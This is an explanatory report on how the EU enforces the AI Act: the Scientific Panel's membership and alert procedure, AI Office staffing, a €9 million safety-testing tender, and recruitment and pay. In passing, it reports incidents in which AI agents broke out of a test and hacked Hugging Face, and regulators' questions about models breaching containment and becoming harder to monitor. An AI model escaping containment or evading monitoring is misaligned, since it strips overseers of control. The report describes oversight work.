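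The European Commission took eight and a half months to choose the panel. It announced the panel in *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026), ten months after providers' duties under the Act took effect and two months before the Commission's enforcement powers were due to begin.

In the end the European Commission met the quotas and also appointed many specialists of the kind Zenner wanted. Its list of members has at least one national of every EU country, including Malta and Cyprus. Forty-nine of the 60 members are nationals of EU or EEA countries, one more than the minimum. Belgium, France, Germany, Italy, Poland, Spain and Sweden have the maximum of three each, and Liechtenstein has none. Of the other eleven members, two each are from Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States, and one each is from Australia, China, Egypt, Switzerland and Ukraine.

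These figures record nationality, which is a poor guide to where people work. ELLIS (2026), a European network of AI researchers, listed ten of its affiliates among the appointees. Alessandro Abate fills an Italian place but works at Oxford, and José Hernández-Orallo fills a Spanish one but works at Cambridge. Sahar Abdelnabi and Maksym Andriushchenko count as Egyptian and Ukrainian, but both work in Tübingen, Germany. The quotas gave every government a compatriot on the panel but did much less to ensure that its members worked in the EU.

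### How a qualified alert works

The panel can issue an alert on two grounds, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026) summarises. Members may suspect that a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level. Or they may suspect that a model meets the conditions for systemic risk, even if it is below the compute threshold. The procedure in the European Commission's regulation then runs as follows:

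1. Members decide to prepare an alert. They can do this at any time and do not need a request from the AI Office.
2. They gather evidence. If three members ask, the chair can have the panel's secretariat, which the AI Office and the Commission's Joint Research Centre provide, organise a hearing with outsiders. A rapporteur can also ask the Office to demand documents from the provider, if at least a third of the panel (20 members) agree. The Office has two weeks to decide whether the request is necessary and proportionate.
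3. The panel votes. An alert needs a majority of all members, which is 31 of the 60.
4. The panel sends the alert through a secure channel, with the facts, its reasons and a contact point for the provider.
5. The AI Office has two weeks to decide whether to use its powers to demand information, evaluate the model or require corrective measures. If it decides against all of these, it closes the alert. If it decides to act, it must first inform the AI Board of member states.
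6. If the Office acts, the secretariat appoints a rapporteur and two contributors from the panel to advise on the measures.

The two-week deadline binds the Office only loosely. The Office can ask the panel for more information, and the alert then counts as incomplete and the two weeks do not run until the panel answers. The Office also only has to make a decision, which can be to do nothing. It must give the panel reasons when it refuses a request for a provider's documents, but the regulation does not require it to give reasons for closing an alert. The pressure on the Office would therefore be mostly political, since officials would be expected to explain themselves if they dismissed a warning from a majority of the Commission's own experts and the model then caused serious harm.

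Confidentiality creates a second difficulty. Only the rapporteur and the contributors may see documents that the Office obtains from a provider for the panel. If the case for an alert rested on those documents, the other 57 members would have to vote largely on their three colleagues' word. Some would reasonably hesitate, and because an alert needs a majority of all members, abstaining has the same effect as voting against. The panel's rules of procedure may allow votes by "silence procedure", which counts members who do not object as agreeing and would make 31 votes easier to reach.

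Members are also not paid to prepare an alert unless the Office has asked for the work. An alert would matter most when the Office has not noticed a danger or does not want to act, so members would probably have to prepare it in their own time. The high threshold is easier to defend. An alert could lead to an investigation of a company and, in the extreme case, to the withdrawal of its model from the European market, and a small group of worried members should not be able to start that alone.

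### Where the members come from

The European Commission describes most of the members as academics. The others work in organisations linked to the public sector, in independent research or in civil society. The ten ELLIS affiliates are all at universities or research institutes. The chair, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, works at Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, as do two other members, Lorenzo Pacchiardi and Hernández-Orallo. According to the University of Cambridge, Charlotte Stix and Anna Katariina Wisakanto used to belong to the same centre. The centre has therefore employed or hosted five members, a twelfth of the panel.

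To count the members from safety organisations, one can assign people to the organisation for which they are best known. That rule gives at least eleven:

| Organisation | Work | Panel members |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Measures what AI systems can do on their own | Michael Chen, Hjalmar Wijk |
| Apollo Research | Tests whether models deceive their developers | Marius Hobbhahn, Charlotte Stix |
| Centre for the Governance of AI | Policy research | Markus Anderljung |
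| FAR.AI | Technical safety research | Adam Gleave |
| Alignment Research Center | Theoretical research on aligning AI with human aims | Jacob Hilton |
| AVERI | Promotes independent audits of AI companies | Miles Brundage |
| Center for AI Safety | Research and advocacy on catastrophic risk | Mantas Mazeika |
| Centre for Long-Term Resilience | Policy research on extreme risks | Cassidy Nelson |
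| The Future Society | AI governance and EU policy | Nicolas Moës, vice-chair |

The table is based on these people's public careers, and some may have changed jobs, so their declarations of interest are a better guide to their current employers. Nelson is the most debatable entry, because she specialises in biosecurity and her think tank covers more than AI. The count of eleven is a minimum, since less well-known members may work for similar groups. But if most of the panel are academics, as the Commission says, fewer than 30 members are not, so people from safety organisations make up between a fifth and a half of the panel, probably much nearer a fifth.

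The distinction between a safety organisation and a university is unclear. Ó hÉigeartaigh counts as an academic under this rule, but he was the first executive director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, which studies threats to humanity's survival. Yoshua Bengio also counts as an academic, despite his warnings about advanced AI. Counting members by outlook instead of employer would give a higher figure, but nobody could do so reliably from a list of names.

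Eleven members cannot win a vote by themselves, since they would need nine more votes to request a provider's documents and twenty to issue an alert. The chair and vice-chair have more influence than other members because the Commission must consult the chair when it picks members for a task. The panel recommended both men by majority vote, so some members from outside the safety organisations must have supported them.

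Four members also helped to write the Code of Practice. Bengio, Matthias Samwald and Anderljung worked on its safety rules, and Céline Castets-Renard on transparency and copyright. They know what each clause was meant to achieve, and the Office will need that knowledge when a company interprets a clause in its own favour. But they may be slow to conclude that a method they chose does not work. This risk seems small with four people out of 60, provided the Commission does not make one of them rapporteur on whether their own rules are adequate.

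Abate's position is more unusual because he is also the AI Office's Lead Scientific Adviser. The Commission still listed him as a panel member in November. The independence rules cover ties to companies, so they do not obviously forbid him from holding both roles, but he now advises the Office while belonging to the body that may have to tell it that it has missed something.

### What the panel has done so far

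The panel held its first meeting before the end of July, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*. The Commission called a special meeting on 9 October, which Executive Vice-President Virkkunen attended. The agenda covered recursive self-improvement, "monitorability" (how well people can follow what a model is doing and why), and incidents in which developers had lost control of models. That summer, OpenAI agents had broken out of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models.

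According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, panel members contributed questions to the information requests the AI Office sent to OpenAI and Anthropic. The Office asked the companies about every case in which a model had breached containment, whether the breach had affected the EU, and what they had changed since. Uuk noted on 24 November that the Commission also wanted to know about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. At least two of the subjects from the October meeting therefore reached the companies within about six weeks.

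It is not clear which questions the panel wrote, or whether the Office would have asked them anyway. But the episode shows why formal alerts may be rare. An alert can lead to a request for information, and here members helped shape such a request without a vote, a reasoned file or a two-week deadline. The informal route is faster as long as the Office wants the panel's help, so members would need an alert mainly if they and the Office disagreed.

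The panel is not known to have issued an alert or published an opinion by late November 2026. On 23 November it held its second regular meeting, the first in person. Members discussed the scope of their initial work in five areas: evaluations; cyber risk; manipulation and other socio-technical risks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; and loss of control. The European Commission also invited them to suggest topics of their own. They were still deciding what to work on almost a quarter of the way through their two-year term. That is slow for a field in which the leading models change every few months, though perhaps not for a new EU body whose 60 members have other jobs.

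### Borrowed time

The panel has brought very few people to Brussels. Members keep their posts in Oxford, Toronto, Linköping or California, join many discussions online, and are paid only for specific tasks. Some have large commitments elsewhere. Bengio, for example, also co-chairs the United Nations' scientific panel on AI, which published its own analysis of the Hugging Face attack, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance*.

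The Scientific Panel's 60 experts add far less working time than a comparison with the AI Office's headcount suggests. The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* puts that headcount at around 125. If each panel member worked one day a month, about a twentieth of a full-time post, all 60 would amount to roughly three full-time officials. They may work more in a busy month, but the panel cannot replace permanent staff who read a provider's safety report from beginning to end and then follow up on the missing parts.

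The panel gives the Office access to people it probably could not have hired. Someone who runs a research organisation is unlikely to give it up for a fixed-term post in the Commission, but may well answer a question about how to test for sabotage. The Commission can also appoint panel members to evaluate a model on its behalf, so a few of these occasional advisers could temporarily become investigators. A member with a secure job elsewhere can also disagree with the Office at little personal risk. Borrowing experts therefore works well for getting a second opinion or responding to an unexpected incident, but badly for routine supervision.

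### Specialists on the panel, interests in the Forum

People can reasonably disagree about whether a panel like this is rightly expert or too narrow. The argument for it is that the work requires testing models for dangerous capabilities, a scarce skill that is common in safety organisations because they began such testing early. A company's own researchers would more easily persuade a more representative panel with less experience of frontier models.

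The case against a panel whose members mostly think about cyberattacks and loss of control is that systemic risk also includes harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights, and people who study those subjects often have different training and priorities. The regulation lists fundamental rights and equality among the kinds of expertise the Commission may need. The call for applicants, however, mentioned these subjects as examples within broader fields, while it devoted two of its eight fields to cybersecurity. Copyright was not among the fields. Such a panel could give slower, less confident advice on a model that discriminates or misleads voters.

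The panel seems to have the right members for its most urgent work but less expertise for the rest. The quotas have helped by obliging the Commission to look beyond the few cities where safety organisations cluster. The members' shared backgrounds are more worrying than the number of specialists, because people who have worked at the same few institutions tend to trust the same methods and could all miss the same flaw.

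On the same day as the panel, the Commission appointed a broader Advisory Forum of 174 members from academia, civil society and industry, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission sets up independent experts to support application of EU rules* (2026). The EU's agencies for fundamental rights and cybersecurity have permanent seats, as do standards organisations. The Forum advises on the whole Act, including technical standards and the practical problems of applying the law.

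The Advisory Forum's members are there partly to represent interests, as are its co-chairs. The European Commission's *The AI Act Advisory Forum holds its second meeting* reports that on 16 November members elected Laura Lázaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy and Technology Europe as co-chair for non-commercial views and Catarina Santos Nunes of the Portuguese company Starkdata as co-chair for commercial views. Starkdata sells an AI analytics platform, so the rule against working for a provider would keep Santos Nunes off the Scientific Panel. At the same meeting, members split into groups to discuss either AI companions or AI agents. A group this large and varied can tell the Office who would object to a rule and why, but it is poorly suited to settling a dispute about an evaluation.

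Only the panel can issue a qualified alert, which leaves digital-rights organisations in a weaker position than safety specialists when a particular model worries them. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Moës briefed the Forum in November on how the two bodies might work together, but no Forum member has a vote on the panel. A rights group with evidence that a model was manipulating voters on a large scale would have to persuade 31 experts, most of whom the Commission chose for their expertise in other subjects. Its best chance of doing so may be a hearing, which the chair can arrange if three panel members ask for one.

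## Whom the AI Office has hired and what it buys from outside

The Scientific Panel's members have other jobs, so the AI Office's own staff supervise model providers day to day. In July 2026 the Office had about 145 people, 38 of them in the AI Safety unit. A few are known to have come from the AI safety field. The Commission took a year and a half to find a head for the unit and about two years to find a Lead Scientific Adviser. It has also hired safety organisations as contractors through a tender worth about €9 million.

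### How many people work there

When the Commission presented the AI Office in May 2024, it said the Office would have more than 140 staff from the start, the Law Society Gazette reported, but reaching that number took about two years. In December 2024 Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, counted only around 85 staff, of whom about 30 were working on the AI Act. The number had passed 125 by September 2025, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*, and the Commission planned to recruit another 35 people by the end of that year, which would have brought the total to about 160. The total was only 145 in July 2026, so the Commission either hired fewer people than planned or lost some of those it had.

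Much lower figures also circulate, because journalists often count only the AI Safety unit. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) counts only that unit, as does a Politico report relayed by the Greek newspaper Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος in *Τεχνητή νοημοσύνη* (2026). *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) repeats a New York Times figure for the unit.

| Date | Whole Office | AI Safety unit | Source |
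|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | about 85 | | Voss |
| September 2025 | more than 125 | | Transformer |
| June 2026 | more than 140 | over 40 | Virkkunen, in Agence Europe |
| 28 July 2026 | | 36 | Stan |
| 30 July 2026 | 145 | 38 | Commission official, in Soares |
| 2 August 2026 | | 37 | Politico, in Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος |
| 27 September 2026 | | about 40 | New York Times, in Uuk |
| 6 October 2026 | about 125 | | AFP, in The New Indian Express |

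The differences between 36, 37 and 38 are too small to matter, and "about 40" is probably one of these numbers rounded up. Virkkunen's "over 40" is harder to explain. She may have included people who had not started yet, or a few people may have left before the end of July.

AFP's figure for the whole Office is probably out of date. On its page about the Office, the European Commission still gives "more than 125 staff", the number Transformer reported in 2025. Officials have edited the page since, as it mentions a political agreement of May 2026, but they seem not to have updated the headcount. The figure of 145 is more reliable because it came with a breakdown by team.

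The Regulation and Compliance unit, which shares the work of supervising model providers, had 34 staff in July 2026, so the two units together had 72 people, half of the Office. But according to a European Commission vacancy notice (2025), the compliance unit also runs a help desk for businesses and a voluntary scheme for companies preparing for the Act, follows the work on technical standards, and helps manage the Office's money and personnel. The number of people who supervise model providers is therefore well below 72. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a safety organisation, told Soares that only about 35 people worked on enforcement.

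### Recruits from the safety field

The Commission does not normally disclose the names of junior officials, so only a few of the unit's specialists are publicly known:

- Jan Brauner, the unit's first member, had been a researcher at the University of Oxford and at RAND, an American research institute.
- Friederike Grosse-Holz came from the UK's AI Security Institute, the former AI Safety Institute.
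- Simon Möller came from Google in Zurich and leads a strand of the unit's AI safety work, according to his LinkedIn profile.
- Wout Schellaert carried out safety-focused evaluations as a consultant for OpenAI in 2023 and joined the Commission in early 2025. He told Politico in the summer of 2026 that he had recently left.

Brauner, Grosse-Holz and Schellaert had worked on AI safety before they joined. Möller's time at Google is also useful, because he saw how a large provider works from the inside, but it does not by itself make him a safety specialist.

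Four people are a poor sample of a unit of nearly 40, and journalists tend to pick out those with the most striking careers. Transformer also reported that the Commission recruited 27 "technology specialists" in two rounds in 2024, but for the whole Office rather than this unit alone. Virkkunen's emphasis on cybersecurity backgrounds suggests that people who had studied deception or loss of control before joining are a minority.

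The unit gets some help with cybersecurity from ENISA, the EU's agency for that field. Agence Europe reported that ENISA supports the Commission department that includes the AI Office. Anthropic offered ENISA access to Mythos, a model whose hacking ability had alarmed governments. No EU agency has comparable experience with loss of control, so the unit has to hire that expertise or buy it.

### The two senior posts

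By June 2024 the Commission had filled every leading position in the Office except head of AI Safety and chief scientific adviser, according to Agence Europe's *Two positions still to be filled on Commission's AI Office* (2024). It filled some of these positions with its own staff. Kilian Gross, for example, had been in charge of AI policy in DG CNECT before he took over the regulatory unit.

The AI Safety unit had no head of its own while the experts wrote the Code of Practice, or when providers' duties began in August 2025. Lucilla Sioli, the head of the whole Office, stood in for a year and a half. Table.Media had relayed a report that the post would go to Dragoș Tudorache, one of the two members who had steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, but he did not take it up.

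In December 2025 the Commission chose Matthieu Delescluse to head the AI Office's safety unit (Bertuzzi, 2025, *Matthieu Delescluse appointed AI safety head in EU Commission's AI office*), and he started in January. Delescluse is a long-serving Commission official who had worked on telecoms policy, roaming charges and the distribution of EU technology funding. He has a doctorate in neuroscience but no particular background in AI safety. That may matter less than it seems, because a head of unit spends much of the time on budgets, procedure and getting decisions through the Commission, and somebody with two decades inside the institutions should be good at that. But the unit would then need a well-regarded scientist to work with him, and it had no Lead Scientific Adviser for his first six months.

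The Commission first looked for a lead scientific adviser among its own staff, as MLex reported in *European Commission turns inward searching for AI lead scientific adviser*. In 2024, Petropoulos and Reddel of the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, wrote in *The EU AI Office needs top scientific talent, not familiar faces* that the EU institutions were very unlikely to already employ anyone with the right qualifications. By then, the British and American safety institutes had recruited researchers from DeepMind and OpenAI. Their main argument was that the choice of adviser would affect later hiring, because good researchers look at who is in charge before they apply and the adviser would influence whom the Office recruited.

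The Commission then advertised the post, with applications due in December 2024. Dozens of people applied, but Kroet found the post still empty in May 2025, and it stayed empty for another year. By the end of July 2026 the Commission had appointed Alessandro Abate.

Abate is Professor of Verification and Control at Oxford. He took his doctorate at Berkeley, then worked at Stanford, the research institute SRI International and TU Delft, according to the European Commission. His department at Oxford describes his field, in *Alessandro Abate appointed Lead Scientific Advisor at The AI Office*, as the verification and control of stochastic systems, which are systems whose behaviour is partly random. Verification means proving mathematically that a system will behave as specified, or will do so with a known probability. Engineers can do this for a system like a flight controller because they can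 write down both its rules and the conditions it operates in. Nobody can yet do it for a large language model, so the Office has to rely on experiments, which can show that a model did something dangerous but not that it never will.

Abate therefore comes from a field close to the study of frontier models. He knows what strong evidence of safety looks like, so a report with little evidence should not easily persuade him. But much of his job is to lead the scientific work on testing and evaluating models together with the safety unit, and for that he will depend on colleagues who have spent years trying to make language models misbehave.

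### The comparison with the UK

People who think the AI Office is too small usually compare it with the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). Most of the figures below come from Transformer, but those for the Office's staff come from Soares.

| | EU AI Office | UK AI Security Institute |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | 145 in July 2026, of whom 38 in AI Safety | about 250 in August 2025, of whom about 90 technical |
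| Initial budget | €46.5 million | £100 million |
| Nationality | EU citizens only | nearly all nationalities, for many technical posts |
| Pay | rigid EU scales | can exceed normal civil-service pay |
| Role | enforces a law | research and testing, with no equivalent law to enforce |

The AISI's 250 people are best compared with the safety unit's 38, since most of the Office works on other things. The AISI is more than six times as large as the unit, and its technical staff alone outnumber the unit by more than two to one. This comparison is a little unfair to the Commission, because its 34 compliance officials do legal work that the AISI needs much less. Some difference in technical staff is also reasonable, because the AISI does original research, while the safety unit can use published research as long as it understands it.

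The nationality rule probably explains part of the gap. Siddhi Pal of Interface, a European think tank, told Transformer that very few Europeans have the right skills, and that many of those who do have moved to the United States or to cities such as London. The Commission also tries to keep a rough balance among its 27 nationalities, though the staffing consultant András Baneth doubted that any formal rule requires it. The British government freed the AISI from much of the usual bureaucracy. Its chair, Ian Hogarth, likened it to "great startups within government". Its recruits included Geoffrey Irving from Google DeepMind and Jade Leung from OpenAI.

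Grosse-Holz left the AISI for the Office, and at least two people left the Office for the AISI in 2025. These numbers are tiny, but the AISI can recruit from a wider pool. A German or French researcher can apply to both employers, while a British or American one can normally apply only to the AISI.

One attraction of working at the Office is that staff can require a company to hand over documents or give access to a model. The AISI cannot match this, because British researchers have no comparable legal powers. Someone who wants to change what companies do might accept a lower salary for those powers. They are less of an attraction if they go unused, so how the Commission enforces the Act may also affect whom it can hire.

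### The demand for 200 staff

In December 2024 Voss demanded that the Office have more than 200 people implementing the AI Act in 2025. According to Transformer, he meant the compliance and safety units alone. Those two units have since reached 72 people, about a third of that number.

The Commission has not adopted his figure but has responded with smaller increases. In November 2025 it was planning to hire 53 people, according to *EU's AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations* (Bertuzzi, 2025). They were to handle enforcement tasks that the Office would take over and a "regulatory sandbox", in which companies try out AI systems under official supervision. By July 2026, 38 additional employees were under discussion. The two plans may overlap, so the numbers can't safely be added together.

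The 38 posts were still only a proposal that depended on the EU's 2027 budget, though AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) presented them as an expansion already under way. At about the same time, the Commission told Politico that it was looking for contract agents for two of the Office's units and that staff numbers would rise considerably during 2027. If all 38 new staff joined the compliance and safety units, those units would have 110 people between them, a little over half the number Voss had wanted two years earlier.

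Eight safety think tanks and dozens of experts also asked the Commission in an open letter to increase staff from 36 to 160 by 2030, according to AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026), a Czech summary. Brando Benifei, who led negotiations on the Act for the Parliament, told AFP that the Office's staffing was nowhere near enough.

It is hard to say what the right number of staff would be. Voss pointed out that the UK already had more than 150 people working on the safety of advanced AI, but that was another government's choice and doesn't show how much work the Act creates. The small number of companies is an argument for a modest unit, but each company has more people working on a single model than the Commission has supervising all the companies. The safety unit also has to cover several kinds of risk. Dividing its 38 people equally among the five risks in the Commission's tender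 would leave seven or eight for each, including managers and assistants.

### The safety tender

The AI Office also pays outside organisations to do part of this work. In May 2025 the Commission opened a €9 million tender for technical help with assessing systemic risks, according to MLex's *Contract for systemic risks under AI Act issued by EU Commission* (2025). BABL AI's *EU AI Office Opens €9 Million Tender for GPAI Safety Monitoring* reports that bids were due by 25 August and that the money comes from the Digital Europe Programme, an EU fund for digital technology.

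The tender has six lots. *Your AI safety org could get EU funding*, a forum post urging safety organisations to bid, puts the total at €9.08 million. It also gives the individual values of four lots, which leaves about €2.3 million for the other two.

| Lot | Subject | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks | €1.8 million |
| 2 | Cyber offence | €2 million |
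| 3 | Loss of control | €1.8 million |
| 4 | Harmful manipulation | €1.2 million |
| 5 | Sociotechnical risks | about €2.3 million together with Lot 6 |
| 6 | Software and methods for evaluating AI agents | see Lot 5 |

The European Commission's tender notice, *Artificial Intelligence Act: Technical Assistance for AI Safety*, describes similar tasks for the contractors on the first five lots. They first hold workshops with the AI Office to work out how a model could lead to harm. For a biological risk, participants might break an attack into steps, from choosing a pathogen to growing it, and identify where a model could help someone who would otherwise fail. The contractors then propose thresholds and build tests to check whether a model crosses them.

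These tests are to be private to the Commission, because a provider could train its model to do well on public tests, or the questions could end up in its training data by accident, and a good score would then prove little. Contractors also fit existing public tests into the same framework and write a standard procedure and report template.

The remaining work continues throughout the contract. Contractors brief the Office regularly on new models, incidents and testing techniques, and carry out difficult evaluations when it needs them. These include red-teaming, in which testers attack a model's safeguards, and uplift studies, in which researchers compare how well people perform a dangerous task with and without a model's help.

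The winners of Lot 1 are the best documented. FAR.AI (2026), in *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium*, announced that it would lead the work for three years, with two partners:

- SecureBio, which assesses biological threats;
- SaferAI, which works on risk modelling and AI governance.

They have three subcontractors. The Centre for the Governance of AI helps with threat modelling, Nemesys Insights covers CBRN threats, and Equistamp does the engineering for the evaluations. FAR.AI is also a subcontractor on Lot 4, where it red-teams for harmful manipulation.

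At least four of the six organisations in the consortium come from the AI safety field or work closely with it. This was SecureBio's second large government contract for biological evaluations, after one from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the American counterpart to the AISI (SecureBio, 2026). The Commission may benefit from what SecureBio learned in that earlier work.

### Whether the contracts build skill inside the Office

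Some of this work should make the Office more capable. The Office can keep using the private tests, agreed thresholds and Lot 6 software after the contractors leave. Officials who take part in the workshops also learn how specialists reason about an attack, which they would not learn from a finished report.

Red-teaming, uplift studies and briefings are closer to hired labour. Hiring outside help makes sense for an uplift study, which can require a laboratory, volunteers and pathogen experts for a few months at a time. No regulator of this size would keep all of that in-house. The UK also buys expertise, despite the AISI's larger staff. According to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *International Resource* (2025), the British government awarded a £720,000 contract to find and recruit the experts who would write the International AI Safety Report.

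Contracts also give the Office access to people it could not employ. FAR.AI and SecureBio are American organisations, and the Centre for the Governance of AI is British, so many of their researchers would not meet the citizenship requirement for Commission staff. The EU's pay scales do not apply to contractors either.

However, the sums are too small to replace a permanent team. Lot 1 comes to €600,000 a year for six organisations. If one specialist costs €120,000 a year, that would pay for five people and leave nothing for laboratories or computing. Procurement is also slow. FAR.AI's announcement came nine months after the tender opened and only half a year before enforcement began.

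The Office also needs its own skilled staff to make good use of the contractors. If FAR.AI reported that a model gives little useful help with a chemical weapon, and the provider's own tests agreed, both could have used the same weak method to draw out the model's abilities. Only someone who has run such tests is likely to notice. How much risk to accept is also a public decision. Contractors can propose a threshold, but officials have to defend it when a company objects, and to do that well they need to understand how the contractors arrived at it.

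The field is so small that the same groups fill several roles. SaferAI is paid under Lot 1 and was also behind a July 2026 letter urging the Commission to use its new powers "with confidence and resolve". Adam Gleave of FAR.AI and Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI sit on the Scientific Panel, whose members may have to judge tests that these two organisations helped to build. The panel's independence rules do not obviously cover this case. The Commission's simplest precaution would be to choose other panel members to review work under Lot 1.

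On balance, the contracts add to the unit's skill more than they replace it, mainly because the Commission kept ownership of the tests and involved its own staff in the risk modelling. That could change if the unit stays at about 40 people while the number of models grows, since it would have less time to check contractors' work. The tests will also become outdated quickly as models improve. FAR.AI's three-year contract ends in early 2029, after which the Office will need another contract or its own staff who can rewrite the tests.

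## How safety specialists enter the EU institutions

Most of the AI Office's technical specialists are contract agents, who work on fixed-term contracts and can stay at the Commission for at most six years. They must be EU citizens, and a typical recruit takes home a little under €4,700 a month. Other routes into the institutions tend to be slower, or suit people who already work for a government or a politician. Since 2022 the safety community has also run a fellowship that prepares people for EU policy jobs, and its organisers claim that about 70% of graduates moved into AI policy and safety.

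### The routes and their limits

Salaries in this table are basic monthly pay, before allowances, deductions and tax.

| Route | Who can use it | Length | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract agent | EU citizens who pass a test and an interview | One year, renewable up to six | €4,449 to €6,445 on entry for graduates |
| Temporary agent | EU citizens chosen for a particular post | Fixed term | From €6,153 for graduates |
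| Permanent official | EU citizens who pass an open competition | Whole career | Same scale as temporary agents |
| Seconded national expert | Mainly national civil servants whose employer will lend them | Usually up to four years | Home salary plus an EU allowance |
| Commission trainee | Graduates | Five months | Grant of roughly €1,500 |
| Parliamentary assistant | People whom a member of the European Parliament picks | Until the member's term ends, at the latest | Set by the member, within Parliament's limits |
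| Joint Research Centre | Mostly scientists, on the EU contracts above | Depends on the contract | EU scales, adjusted for local prices |

In the European Commission's *Make a Difference* (2026), a call for legal officers at the AI Office, the Commission explains that it uses contract agents where it has too few officials in a specialised field. It uses temporary agents to fill vacant posts or do "highly specialised tasks". Testing a model for deception sounds highly specialised, yet the Office mostly hires contract agents to do it, and they earn less. On the temporary-agent scale in Fusion for Energy's *Remuneration* (2025), the lowest graduate grade starts 22% above the basic pay of a contract agent with five years' experience. (Fusion for Energy is the EU body for the ITER fusion reactor, and EU bodies share the same scales.)

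euemployment.eu (2026), an independent site about EU jobs, argues that contract agents in the graduate group do much the same work as junior temporary agents. It attributes the difference to national governments, which pressed the Commission to cut costs after the financial crisis of 2008–09. The Commission could therefore pay its AI specialists more without touching the pay scales, but it would need temporary posts, and the EU budget limits how many of those it has.

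Permanent officials have the most secure jobs but usually wait the longest to be hired. Candidates who pass a competition run by the European Personnel Selection Office (EPSO) go on a reserve list and still need a department to hire them. This can easily take more than a year, and few people with offers from AI companies will wait that long. Existing Commission employees have nevertheless filled much of the AI Office. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Why work at the EU AI Office?* (2024), 60 of the planned 140 staff already worked at the Commission. Matthieu Delescluse, the head of the AI Safety unit, also came from within the Commission.

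Secondment is open to staff of national ministries and public AI institutes, but largely closed to staff of non-profits. The employer keeps paying the salary, and the EU adds an allowance. *Monthly salaries examples*, from the EU's anti-money-laundering authority (AMLA) in Frankfurt, gives a daily rate of €180.65 from January 2026, before an adjustment for local prices. None of the AI Office's publicly known safety specialists joined on secondment.

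The Commission's traineeship, known as the Blue Book scheme, lets people see the institution from the inside. *EAs interested in EU policy*, a 2023 forum post, called it one of the main pathways into an EU policy career. Candidates apply in January to start in October, or in August to start the following March. The traineeship does not itself lead to a job at the Commission, so former trainees who want to work at the AI Office still have to go through one of the other routes.

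Parliament can be a much quicker route, because members choose their own assistants. An assistant can also help negotiate a law, as Kai Zenner did with the AI Act. But the job depends on one politician and involves amendments and meetings far more than testing models.

The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, suits people who want to remain researchers. The AI Office planned to work on model evaluation with the centre's specialists in algorithmic transparency. Many of them are in Seville, where the EU multiplies pay by 0.924 to reflect Spanish prices.

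### The call of July 2026

The AI Office's latest large recruitment round shows how the contract-agent route works. In the European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026), the Commission estimated that it would have about 40 openings during 2027, mainly in the Regulation and Compliance unit (A.2) and the AI Safety unit (A.3). Applicants had until midday on 8 September 2026 to express interest in one of four profiles:

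- technology specialist, in function group IV, the group for graduates;
- legal officer, also in group IV;
- operations specialist, also in group IV, who keeps track of the Office's dealings with each provider;
- paralegal, in function group III, which covers executive and drafting work.

The Commission divided the technology profile into ten kinds of specialist. AI safety specialists would have experience in areas such as model evaluations, interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) or alignment. Others would know about a particular risk, such as loss of control or biological weapons, or about computer chips, forecasting or securing model weights. The profile also included social scientists who run experiments on AI's effects on society.

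The Commission's requirements for technology specialists were looser in 2026 than in 2024. In 2024 they needed a master's degree in a technical or other relevant subject and at least a year's work in a technical job, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The AI Office is hiring*. In 2026 the Commission didn't specify a subject or a number of years' experience for them, though function group IV still requires a university degree of at least three years. It was stricter with lawyers, who needed two or three years' experience, depending on their degree, including hands-on compliance work.

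The selection has several steps, and expressing interest is only the first:

1. Candidates register in EPSO's database for contract agents, known as CAST, and fill in a separate form for the AI Office.
2. When a post becomes vacant, the Commission searches the forms for the best matches.
3. It may invite those people to sit multiple-choice tests, to an interview, or both. Nobody can start work without having passed the tests.
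4. The person it chooses provides proof of qualifications and experience.

For the parallel legal post, the Commission also describes an interview panel, a medical check and a nine-month probation period. It holds the interviews in English and possibly a second EU language.

Candidates must be EU citizens. They also need a thorough knowledge of one official EU language and a satisfactory knowledge of another, which would rule out an Irish engineer who speaks only English. In the legal call, the Commission encourages applicants from 14 countries with too few nationals on its staff, including Germany, the Netherlands, Poland and Sweden. But it also says that it reserves no posts for any nationality and recruits on merit, so the pressure for national balance is weaker here than on the Scientific Panel.

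Successful candidates receive a one-year contract that the Commission can extend to six years in total. Their official category is "contract staff for auxiliary tasks", though they may have to decide whether a frontier model is safe. The Commission also kept the right to postpone or stop the recruitment, so a candidate could pass every step and still not be hired.

### What a specialist earns

Pay depends on experience and family as well as grade. The European Defence Agency's *Remuneration* (2025) lists starting grades of 13 for graduates with less than five years' experience, 14 for those with five to 17 years, and 16 for those with more. According to euemployment.eu, someone who joins with 4.9 years' experience does not move up on reaching five and has to wait for a promotion.

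The example below is for a single person with no children who moved to Brussels from another country and is at the first step of grade 14. The figures are from euemployment.eu, and the tax is an estimate.

| Monthly item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Basic salary | €5,034 |
| Expatriation allowance (16%) | +€805 |
| Pension contribution | −€659 |
| Health, accident and unemployment insurance | −€111 |
| EU tax | −€385 |
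| Solidarity levy | −€28 |
| Take-home pay | about €4,660 |

The deduction is so small because EU staff pay this tax to the EU and owe no national income tax on their salary. In the contract-agent edition of Fusion for Energy's *Remuneration* (2025), the examples for grade 13 come to about €4,220 a month in Brussels once the adjustment for local prices is removed, so €4,660 for the next grade up is plausible.

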